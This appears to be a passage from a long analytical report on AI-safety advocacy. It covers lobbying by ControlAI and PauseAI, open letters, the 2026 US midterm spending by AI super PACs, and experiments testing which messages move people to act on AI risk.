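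### Emails and visits from constituents

Campaigners ask constituents to write because ignoring a voter is riskier for a representative than ignoring an expert. PauseAI's email tool, Activoice, lets a supporter send a personalised message to a politician in under a minute, and each national chapter chooses its own targets. In the first campaign, before the AI summit in India in February 2026, supporters from twelve chapters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. The French chapter's later campaign about jobs produced an estimated 1,000 or more emails. PauseAI is the only source for these figures, and its leaders do not name a policy that the emails changed.

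Da Rui and Fournes argue that representatives notice constituents who take time out of busy lives to work out whom to contact and what to say. Activoice saves constituents time by doing much of that work for them, so a politician who recognises the tool may give the messages less weight.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a post by lgonza, gives a better estimate of what emails achieve. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 by spring 2026, and the post estimates that these persuaded perhaps five to ten lawmakers to sign the group's campaign statement, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The post discloses a conflict of interest, as it was written by members of a group that ControlAI staff helped to found.

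Visiting politicians is slower but more personal. A maths teacher with no political connections who helped found PauseAI Australia began emailing and meeting politicians in early 2025. In a reply to da Rui and Fournes, he reported that direct contact works, though "way too gradually". This is his assessment of his own work, but few volunteers are as candid about theirs.

### Briefings for lawmakers

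ControlAI has run the movement's best-documented lobbying campaign. Its staff write to British lawmakers, brief them on the risk of extinction, ask them to sign a statement, and encourage those who sign to raise the subject in Parliament. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* describes superintelligence as a danger to national and global security and calls on Britain to introduce the binding regulation it had promised for the most powerful AI systems, but does not call for a ban.

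ControlAI reports that about three staff members, starting without contacts in December 2024, had obtained 125 signatures by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. It also reports that nearly half of the lawmakers who were not already supporters before their meeting signed. ControlAI publishes supporters' names, so anyone can check many of the signatures. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reported a total of more than 125 in July.

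lgonza compares this with eight other British campaigns and places ControlAI at or near the top for speed. The comparison flatters it. The 125 include 32 members of the devolved legislatures, and only about half of the other 93 are MPs. The People's Pledge, which campaigned from 2011 for a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, though it had a wealthy chairman and a sympathetic press. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which began in 2005, helped to produce an actual law, the Climate Change Act. It did so with about 200,000 people writing to their MPs, support that ControlAI has never had.

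ControlAI also spends most of its time with backbenchers, who have little power over government policy. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 documented AI-related meetings with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI.

Signing commits a lawmaker to very little. Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, told Ahmed that success for her would include recognition of superintelligence as a security threat and "serious and significant investment in UK sovereign AI capabilities". People who want to halt frontier training might not expect her to want that investment.

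The campaign has nevertheless put its subject before Parliament. Two debates in the Lords followed the briefings. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled an amendment that would let ministers order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a similar power in the Lords. The government rejected the idea, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

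On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage British security because it can displace or get around the human authorities. It would make developing such a system a crime, require ministers to seek a global ban, and have the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could go into building one.

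Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to pursue an international agreement during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government did not consider the bill the right approach. Backbench bills rarely become law without government support, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out. Mondaq did not expect this one to get much further than its second reading, scheduled for 13 November.

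Burnham then moved some way towards the campaigners' position. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and promised to make control of it the main goal of the G20 presidency, as Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports. The September letter had asked for something similar, but 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributes his concern to conversations with the government's AI Security Institute and the leaders of AI labs. His proposals include independent checks on developers and quick reporting of incidents, but not a ban on superintelligence.

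A committee of MPs went further that month and called for a regulator with the power to pause high-risk training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Former AI company employees had given evidence at the committee's hearings. ControlAI may have made such ideas easier for MPs to take seriously, but the former employees' evidence is a more direct explanation. The government does not have to adopt the committee's recommendations.

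The record is thinner outside Britain. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea Miotti, 2026) counts 279 lawmakers briefed by March 2026, along with more than 90 US congressional offices. It credits ControlAI, which Miotti founded, with a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. PauseAI's German chapter says it has briefed over 40 members of the Bundestag.

PauseAI's conference at the European Parliament in February 2026 was both a briefing and a show of support. Ondřej Kolář, a Czech member, co-hosted it with the group, the AI researcher Stuart Russell gave the keynote, and eight members of the Parliament attended. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the Parliament, suggested extending its code of practice for general-purpose AI towards conditional limits on development above certain levels of capability. This would be a gain for PauseAI because the limits would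 apply before a company had finished a model. So far it is one politician's suggestion, and the account comes from PauseAI.

### Open letters

Organisers of open letters seek signatories who carry weight with different audiences. A politician who would not take a position alone can then cite a general or a Nobel laureate who has already taken it. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence was designed for this. Besides Steve Bannon, its signatories included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk*, Miotti cites them as evidence of political momentum for a ban.

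*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that legislators on both sides of the Atlantic took up the demand less than a year later. In addition to Sobel's bill, there is an American one, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would also pause AI development more generally until the US had established safety regulations, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

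The statement may have made these bills easier to propose, but ControlAI's direct lobbying is a more obvious cause, at least in Britain. No government has enacted the ban, and Pinsent Masons thought the American bill was unlikely to succeed while the Trump administration and Republicans in Congress favoured AI development.

Signatures on a famous letter do not carry over to other campaigns. On UK Parliament's petitions website, the government must respond to a petition that reaches 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers debating one that reaches 100,000. A petition there asking Britain to act on superintelligence, open until 20 September 2026, had 63 signatures at one count. The Statement on Superintelligence presumably got far more signatures because of celebrities and publicity from a well-funded organisation.

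In July 2026 staff at AI companies issued a letter of their own, "Pacing the Frontier". These staff fall outside the movement as defined here, but campaigners gain from such letters because insiders are hard to dismiss as ignorant of the technology. In September the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" AI development. The shared word makes it plausible that the letter influenced them, but the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation had put them under pressure, and either could account for the timing. Miotti was not satisfied, because he thinks reaching superintelligence more slowly would still lead to extinction.

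### Scrutiny of companies

Watchdogs compare what a company has promised with what it has done, and publicise the difference. They hope this will embarrass the company and lead regulators, customers or its own staff to ask questions. The Midas Project specialises in this work, but the best-documented case comes from PauseAI's British chapter.

In 2025, 60 policymakers signed the chapter's open letter to Demis Hassabis about Google DeepMind's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. TIME covered the story. According to da Rui and Fournes, the article that broke the story was the first to establish that Google DeepMind had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to the model before release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to the model's successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

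This is the clearest change in company conduct that any of the groups can point to. It bears directly on safety because testers can warn of a dangerous capability only if they see a model in time. But the account is PauseAI's own, and Google may already have planned to grant access. Da Rui and Fournes point out that access followed the letter but do not explicitly claim that the letter caused it. Granting access to one model also does not oblige Google to grant access to the next.

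*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to expect partial victories of this kind. It examined 43 cases in which people made explicit demands of those who build, use or govern AI. The organisations challenged often denied responsibility, played down the harm, withheld information, or made a limited concession to gain time. Even successful challenges often won only partial or reversible changes, so the paper advises campaigners to keep up the pressure after a win until the change has taken place.

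One example from Pi and colleagues is the British students who forced the withdrawal of an algorithm that had set their A-level grades. The students could show who had suffered and which system was responsible, and the researchers found that such clarity affects whether a challenge succeeds. Campaigners against extinction from AI are mostly warning about something that has not happened, so a specific broken promise or an incident like the Hugging Face attack is very useful to them. The study cannot show how often scrutiny works, because the researchers chose well-documented cases rather than a representative sample.

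### Videos and books for the public

A book or video can reach people who would never attend a meeting, and its makers hope that some of those people will then act. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to rally "enough key decision-makers and regular people", in the words of their institute, MIRI (2025). On its website, MIRI asks readers to contact their representatives and to pledge to march on Washington.

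The book became a New York Times bestseller, and speakers have cited it in the US Congress and the House of Lords, according to the notice for Harvard Law School's *A Conversation with Nate Soares* (2026). In February 2026, US Representative Brad Sherman referred to the book when he announced that he was pushing legislation to keep AI controllable. MIRI (2026) welcomed this as a sign that policymakers were beginning to recognise the danger, but still considered international action necessary. The book may have influenced more politicians than have said so. It has done poorly at recruiting marchers, judging by the thousand or so pledges.

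Videos are harder to assess, because view counts don't show whether anyone wrote to a representative afterwards. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours produces a video series called AI in Context, which MIRI promotes to its subscribers.

The industry's allies believe this publicity has an effect. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative view of the technology. His complaint is weak evidence that the publicity is affecting public opinion, since he had an interest in making public worry look manufactured. Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed incendiary rhetoric for the petrol bomb thrown at Sam Altman's home. An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. That does not show that the book caused the attack, but it gave the industry a way to associate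 a call for a treaty with violence.

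## What happened when AI safety entered elections?

In the 2026 US midterm elections, supporters and opponents of stricter AI rules each spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional candidates. Two authors of state AI laws won seats in November, and voters opposed data centres almost everywhere the question was on the ballot. Donald Trump's Republicans lost heavily in the same elections, so it is hard to tell how much the spending contributed to these results.

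### How the money works

A super PAC may not give to candidates or coordinate with them, so it mostly buys its own advertising for or against them. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) calls this spending independent expenditure. A super PAC must name its donors, but some allied nonprofits do not have to. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) describes how corporations and very rich people have spent growing sums through both kinds of group since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010.

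Each of the two biggest AI networks has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, so the same donors can appeal to opposite audiences. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes an ad in Utah that praised the Democrat Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA", and one in Texas that called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Neither line is about AI. The ads only have to help the candidates, who can find out who paid for them.

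The model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that Fairshake's backers built up a huge fund, then punished candidates who opposed the rules they wanted and helped allies in both parties. Much of the effect comes from fear. A legislator who has watched a colleague lose after a barrage of attack ads may drop a bill before anyone spends a dollar against her.

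### The main spenders

Leading the Future, which Greg Brockman of OpenAI and others launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single federal law that would override the states' AI laws. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which compiles FEC filings, lists $25 million from each of the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million jointly from Brockman and his wife, Anna. The network also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to disclose its donors, according to Citation Needed.

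Public First started a few months later as a counterweight. Its leaders, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, are both former members of Congress. They want binding rules for frontier developers and hope to win support from both parties. Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network, and some of the company's researchers have donated to the network's super PACs.

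*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) classes the other two groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, as "AI populists", who object more to who controls AI than to the technology itself. Shaunna Thomas launched Guardrails Alliance in June 2026 to make the AI industry's money "politically toxic". Its donors include employees of AI companies and two unions of teachers and academics. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, runs Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Gage lists Democratic Party donors among the populists' backers but does not list Tomorrow Together's backers separately. Both groups concentrated on defeating candidates they saw as friendly to the industry.

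### Why the totals disagree

NDTV Profit (2026) reports much larger totals for the two big networks than Gage, who relies on FEC filings up to 6 November.

| Camp | Total in NDTV Profit | Independent expenditures in Gage |
|---|---|---|
| Against strict rules | Leading the Future: at least $54 million | $27.9 million |
| For strict rules | Public First: over $63 million, by its own count | $44.4 million, including the two populist groups |

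The FEC figures cover only spending for or against federal candidates. They leave out staff, policy advertising, and spending on state elections, such as the $2 million or more that Leading the Future spent on ads for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida. These costs probably explain much of the gap, although NDTV Profit gives no breakdown.

Leading the Future's fundraising claims are harder to interpret. NOTUS (2026) reported that the network said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found $50.8 million in the filings. The larger figure included money raised by nonprofits that do not report to the FEC in the same way, and it may have included pledges. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network was claiming over $140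 million by April. NDTV Profit later described that sum as "committed".

The lead super PAC had raised $75.54 million by the end of March and $75.98 million by 14 October, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026), so it raised less than half a million dollars in over six months. It had paid out $52.16 million, but $47 million of that went to other committees, and it made no independent expenditures of its own. Adding those transfers to what the other committees then spent would count the same money twice.

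Counts of direct election spending differ too. Molly White's tracker puts it at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), while Gage's figure is $72.3 million for both camps, probably because the trackers include different committees. The money can also be hard to trace. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this breaks disclosure rules. The committees' reports on the last weeks of the campaign were not due until 3 December.

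By any of these counts, the AI groups were smaller than the biggest spenders. Fairshake spent $166 million, and Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the elections.

### The New York primary

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, which state legislator Alex Bores lost to Micah Lasher. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026) puts the pro-regulation side's spending at $19 million, presumably because it also counts allied groups.

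The groups supporting Bores spent roughly twice as much as Leading the Future, although *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) attributes his defeat to Big Tech's money. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence that voters opposed regulation. At most, Leading the Future kept Bores, who wrote an AI law, out of Congress and gave other state legislators a reason to be nervous.

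The super PAC lost further donations as a result. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million. In October Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the super PAC's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson that he would not donate again. Bores claimed that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". As a losing candidate, he had an obvious reason to say so, but the donors' behaviour suggests that he was partly right.

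Both networks then largely withdrew from contested races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. Carson had planned to spend in 50 to 60 races, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), but Public First backed 17 congressional candidates.

### The November results

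Public First helped elect two candidates to the House who had written state AI laws. Scott Wiener, the California legislator who wrote SB 1047, won in San Francisco, and Manny Rutinel won Colorado's 8th district after making his work on AI regulation central to his campaign.

The industry's worst defeat was in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. In the final weeks, Building the Future, a super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, though Gage could find only $3.2 million of this in FEC records. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Carson concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you". But Andrews had also campaigned for phone-free schools and more protection for children online, so data centres alone can't explain her victory.

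### Why the win rates mislead

Leading the Future had a higher win rate than Public First. NDTV Profit counted 41 winners among the 48 congressional candidates it backed, with two races still undecided, against 10 of 17 for Public First. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its win rate doesn't show whether its money made a difference. The network lost all three competitive general-election races it entered: Graham's, and House races in Montana and North Carolina. The tally also leaves out its most prominent success, the defeat of Bores, because it covers only candidates the network backed.

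A gift to a candidate who is likely to win anyway may still buy access, though not necessarily agreement. Donalds endorsed state AI regulations that Leading the Future's funders oppose. McAdams, one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" after he won.

Public First's results divide sharply by party. Gage names four Democrats it backed who won (Wiener, Rutinel, Brian Poindexter in Ohio and Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania) and four Republicans who lost, with Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska as an exception. Public First backed all of them, so party seems to have mattered far more than its support. In Florida's 25th district, Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer, against Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported during the primaries. Moskowitz won, which a forecaster might have predicted without considering AI.

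The populists have the most impressive record. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, as did all five of Guardrails Alliance's. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists, so the groups' targets were ten people in total, nine of them Republicans. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, which CBS News (2026) attributed mainly to economic frustration and disapproval of Trump. The tenth target, Jimmy Gomez, was a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. His defeat is the most informative result because Democratic gains cannot easily explain it, although it is only one race.

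### Separating the money from the wave

An analyst could begin by comparing the targets with similar candidates whom the AI groups left alone. Suppose that a targeted Republican won by 5 points in 2024 and lost by 4 in 2026, a swing of 9 points. If comparable Republicans elsewhere suffered a swing of 8, the groups' ads might account for the remaining point. She would have lost by 3 without them. (The numbers are invented.)

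The groups chose their races, which makes their effect hard to measure. Building the Future entered South Carolina when Graham already looked vulnerable, so a simple comparison could make its ads seem to have cost Graham votes. The same problem affects a finding in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) that Democrats who featured data centres in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason attributes this to Republicans also turning against data centres, which left Democrats little to attack. It is just as possible that Democrats used those ads most in seats that were hard to win.

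A randomised trial would avoid the problem: a super PAC could show its ads in a random half of a district's neighbourhoods and compare the votes. Failing that, researchers could compare similar people in the same district who see different ads because they live on opposite sides of a television market boundary. The tallies made after the election used neither method.

There is somewhat better evidence that the issue itself mattered. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), survey researchers report that people who opposed data centres were more likely to intend to vote Democratic, after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. But some of these people may have adopted the view because Democratic candidates held it.

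Deterrence depends on what legislators do next, so none of this would measure it. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's spending. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. His network mostly wants to stop laws, which is much easier than passing them, so it could lose most of its close races and still get much of what it wants.

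### The data-centre votes and the exit poll

Voters also decided 41 local measures on data centres. Gage counts 40 that went against the industry, with one exception in Harwood, North Dakota, while Reason counts two exceptions. The measures ranged from bans to zoning rules, and 21 of those that passed were in Ohio, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). Such measures probably reach the ballot mostly where opponents are already strong, so the 40 out of 41 result overstates opposition in the average town. The local campaigns raised many complaints other than catastrophic risk, and a company that cannot build in one town can still train the same model elsewhere.

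Candidates had noticed the anger over data centres well before election day. According to ynet's summary of a Politico investigation, no Democratic election ad mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in this cycle. The AI super PACs are unlikely to have caused most of that increase.

Campaigners are most likely to quote NBC's exit poll. Gage reports that 56 per cent of respondents called "AI and data centers" either crucial to their vote or a major factor in it. Reason says the same poll asked about "AI data centers". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also uses that phrase, but for the network's own exit poll. The two descriptions of NBC's poll imply different questions. If NBC asked about AI data centres, its 56 per cent includes people who care about electricity bills and have no opinion on superintelligence.

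The figure also combines "crucial" and "major" responses, and voters could give either response for several issues. A majority of voters cared about the subject, but when NBC asked in October for the single most important issue facing the country, only 3 per cent chose AI data centres. NBC's exit poll also found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. That result is closer to the movement's concerns, although voters could have been thinking of jobs or children.

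### The dispute over Anthropic's money

Supporters of Anthropic's donations can argue that regulation needed a rich backer. Leading the Future already had a large fund before Public First existed, and without a rival network, a legislator considering a law like the RAISE Act would have faced only threats. ynet's article argues that the spending for Bores showed politicians they would have financial support if they took on the technology giants. The grassroots groups could not have provided that support, since Anthropic's $40 million is more than sixty times what PauseAI had spent in total by mid-2026.

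Critics say Anthropic is paying to shape the rules that will govern it. Campaign Legal Center includes the company in a small group of companies, executives and investors who together gave over $180 million to advance their preferred policies. In March, an article by Usamah Andrabi in *The Nation* called spending by companies like Anthropic as deceptive and destructive as the pro-Israel lobby's. The magazine illustrated the article with an ad for Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina congresswoman who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. A Public First super PAC spent more than $1.6 million to help her survive a primary challenge from the progressive Nida Allam. Even if Foushee would have taken the same positions without that help, she now owes something to a network that depends on one of the companies her commission considers.

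Leading the Future's backers also argue that regulation protects established companies, because large developers can afford compliance costs that would put a start-up out of business. This is a fair concern about any law that Anthropic supports, but it is an odd argument from a network whose major donors include the president of OpenAI, which is itself a large developer.

Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending Anthropic's gift on elections. But if the nonprofit would have paid for policy work anyway, the gift frees other donors' money for elections.

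Anthropic may be sincere about the danger and still narrow what the network asks for. Libnanews lists Public First's goals as transparency, risk monitoring and public protection. None of these requires a halt to training, so campaigners for a pause have little reason to expect help from Public First. Backing a bill that Anthropic opposed would be a good sign of the network's independence.

The Democratic Party may soon make this kind of help awkward to accept. In November, the Democratic National Committee presented a rule for the party's official debates among candidates for the 2028 presidential nomination. To take part, candidates must pledge to denounce certain outside ads that support them or attack their primary rivals. The rule applies to ads from any federal super PAC, so a candidate whom Public First wanted to help might have to denounce its ads.

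## What turns worry about AI into participation?

Many people worry about AI, but few take organised action on it. In NBC's exit poll in November 2026, more than half of American voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their vote, yet that month's marches in San Francisco and London drew only hundreds of people. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, calls this a "mobilization gap" in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its Manifund proposal for funding to study the problem.

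### Agreeing, caring and turning up

Campaigners do well in surveys, where agreeing with a statement takes a few seconds and requires no action afterwards. Diffusion's *UK Compass*, which draws on a survey of 2,774 UK adults, found that 69 per cent were concerned about AI's future and 19 per cent were excited. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports research by King's College London in which 41 per cent of the British public were afraid of AI, 24 per cent thought it was positive for humanity and 39 per cent disagreed that it was.

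Salience, or how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, is harder to achieve. People can fear many things at once, so a frightening issue can still have little salience. In Chapman University's 2026 survey of American fears, AI "harming the political process" came third and AI "hurting the economy" seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). But only 3 per cent told NBC in October that AI data centres were the country's most important issue. Someone who worries mainly about superintelligence might not have picked that answer, so the figure for AI as a whole could be somewhat higher.

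The careers organisation 80,000 Hours argues in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities already want AI developed more carefully, but that governments will confront AI companies only if voters make the issue one of their top two or three priorities.

Even people who care a great deal may not give up an evening for a meeting, and many act alone instead. Some use AI less, and a company might notice the lost custom, though a member of parliament would not. In a Deltapoll survey of 2,055 UK adults in June 2026, 42 per cent said they deliberately limited how much AI they used, largely because of privacy and security, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use as popularity starts*.

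| What people do | Where | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Want stronger laws on AI | UK, Diffusion's survey | 85 per cent |
| Deliberately limit their own use of AI | UK, June 2026 | 42 per cent |
| Name AI data centres as the country's most important issue | US, October 2026 | 3 per cent |
| Join a march against the AI race | London, November 2026 | Hundreds |

The rows describe different people in two countries, so they do not show where any one person stopped. They do suggest that low salience is only part of the problem. Three per cent of American voters is several million people, and almost none of them have been to a protest about AI. More encouragingly, Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* found that supporters of regulation were more politically active than other people and more likely to vote, although their activity may be for other causes.

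### Eleven arguments, tested on 3,467 people

Social Change Lab ran its experiment in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards. They randomly assigned participants to arguments about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. Social Change Lab describes the trial in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*. It tested 11 arguments, on harms including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction.

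The environmental argument scored highest on the trial's index of mobilisation and extinction scored lowest. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder who wants campaigners to change their message, gives some of the scores. Environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The low score for job loss is surprising because people often mention jobs first when asked what worries them about AI, and it suggests that a common worry can be a weak motive for action.

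The researchers also gave participants a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter had signed it by the end of the study. A signature is a better outcome measure than a promise, but participants had an argument fresh in their minds and the petition in front of them, which may have made them more likely to sign. The figure covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show whether readers of the environmental argument signed more often than readers of the extinction argument.

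An index is difficult to convert into an effect size. A score of 100 against 14 does not mean that the environmental argument moved seven times as many people, because the index does not count people. If each participant read one argument, about 315 people read each. With groups of that size, if 25 per cent of one group signed the petition, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to seven percentage points between that group and another. The trial could therefore distinguish the top of the ranking from the bottom more reliably than it could distinguish arguments ranked next to each other.

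The essay lists three predictors of action in the trial: anger, a sense that the harm is arriving now, and concern for others. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Social Change Lab may have expected this, because in Waging Nonviolence in 2025 it had already put grievance first among five ingredients of a successful movement. The researchers could randomise which argument people read but not how angry it made them, so people who already distrusted technology companies may have been both angrier and readier to act.

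Anger also works better for some actions than others. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* reports research finding that outrage helps petitions circulate but does not always bring signatures. One of the researchers, Leach, points out that platforms amplify emotional content because it holds attention. A campaign that judges its messages by how often people share them could reach many people but gain few members.

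The timing is probably the most serious limit, because March 2026 was four months before the Hugging Face attack and participants had no such example in mind. News affected the answers even during the trial. According to the essay, anger about child safety surged in participants' written responses in the week when the scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok drew the most attention. The original proposal also included an American study, but according to the essay, the United States still had no comparable trial.

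Behaviour outside the laboratory partly fits the ranking. Seattle adopted a moratorium on data centres after residents generated more than 96,000 emails to the city council, Truthout reports, while PauseAI's first email campaign produced only thousands. However, Seattle residents also had a council that could reject a particular proposal, and volunteers opposing superintelligence have no planning meeting where it could be voted down. Some of the environmental argument's advantage may come from having an obvious next step.

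### The case against leading with extinction

An earlier paper, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), reached the same view of extinction messages. It comes mainly from the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that three years of prominent warnings produced headlines but no mass movement. They accept that the danger is real but think most people cannot easily engage with it, for three reasons.

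The first obstacle is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and worldview, so they may dismiss a message like "everyone dies" even if it catches their attention. The second is exponential growth bias, the habit of underestimating anything that keeps doubling. Much of the argument for urgency depends on AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which sounds unrealistic to someone who expects steady progress. The third is the self-reference effect. People remember and respond to things they can connect with their own lives, which is hard to do with an AI takeover because nobody has lived through one.

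The same psychology makes other harms easier to communicate. Trippenbach and colleagues point to the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. A parent can easily imagine a lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot. After newspapers reported the death of Adam Raine, a boy whose parents linked his suicide to ChatGPT, searches for "AI regulation" rose from close to zero, according to the same paper.

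Terror management theory is the weakest of these supports. Many Labs 4, a large replication project, failed to reproduce the theory's basic finding that a reminder of death makes people defend their worldview. The theory also has trouble explaining why fear of nuclear war brought enormous crowds onto the streets in the early 1980s. The paper's explanation is that people then had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombing of their own cities. If that is right, the obstacle to participation is the lack of an example of the danger rather than the mention of death, and the Hugging Face attack is at least a small example.

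Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to test 18 messages they had written, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times. A message scored zero if respondents picked it as most and least compelling equally often.

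Jobs came first, followed by children. The three messages about children did about equally well. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages well but cannot show how persuasive any of them is. If six messages would each bring between 20 and 22 people in a thousand to a meeting, respondents would still have to pick a worst one every time, and the lowest-ranked message would look like a failure. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to warn about extinction. In the mental health theme, one line about AI as a therapist did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's average.

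Extinction messages came last in both experiments, but the results are less clear about what campaigners should say instead. Messages about jobs came first in the American test and well behind those about the environment in the British one. The American test had no environmental messages. In focus groups for the American paper, participants cared deeply about losing work but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility, which suggests that worry about jobs may lead people to retrain rather than join a campaign.

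### Would concrete messages recruit the right people?

The main objection to this evidence is that people recruited by a message may support only the demand it makes. A resident who joins over water use may be satisfied if the data centre moves to the next county, and a parent may be satisfied with an age limit on chatbots. Neither has been asked to support a halt to frontier training. PauseAI's Australian chapter already has this problem on a small scale.

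In an invented example, a campaign about jobs brings in 100 people, 20 of whom come to support a pause, while a campaign about extinction brings in 40, of whom 30 do. The jobs campaign looks far more successful in a message test but leaves the organisation with fewer supporters of a pause. If 40 of the 100 came to support one, the jobs campaign would produce more supporters. Neither experiment measured how many recruits change their minds after they join, so the two experiments can't settle the dispute.

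*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* expects people's concern to broaden. Its main example is the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager whose father campaigned about the harmful content that Instagram had shown her. The story of one child became a story about how companies design their platforms, and it contributed to the Online Safety Act, which covers much more than the original complaint. Independent testing and incident reporting might likewise begin as protections for children and later apply to the most capable models. The essay acknowledges that this step is unproven. Such rules would also be some way from a pause, since the Online Safety Act regulates platforms that continue to grow.

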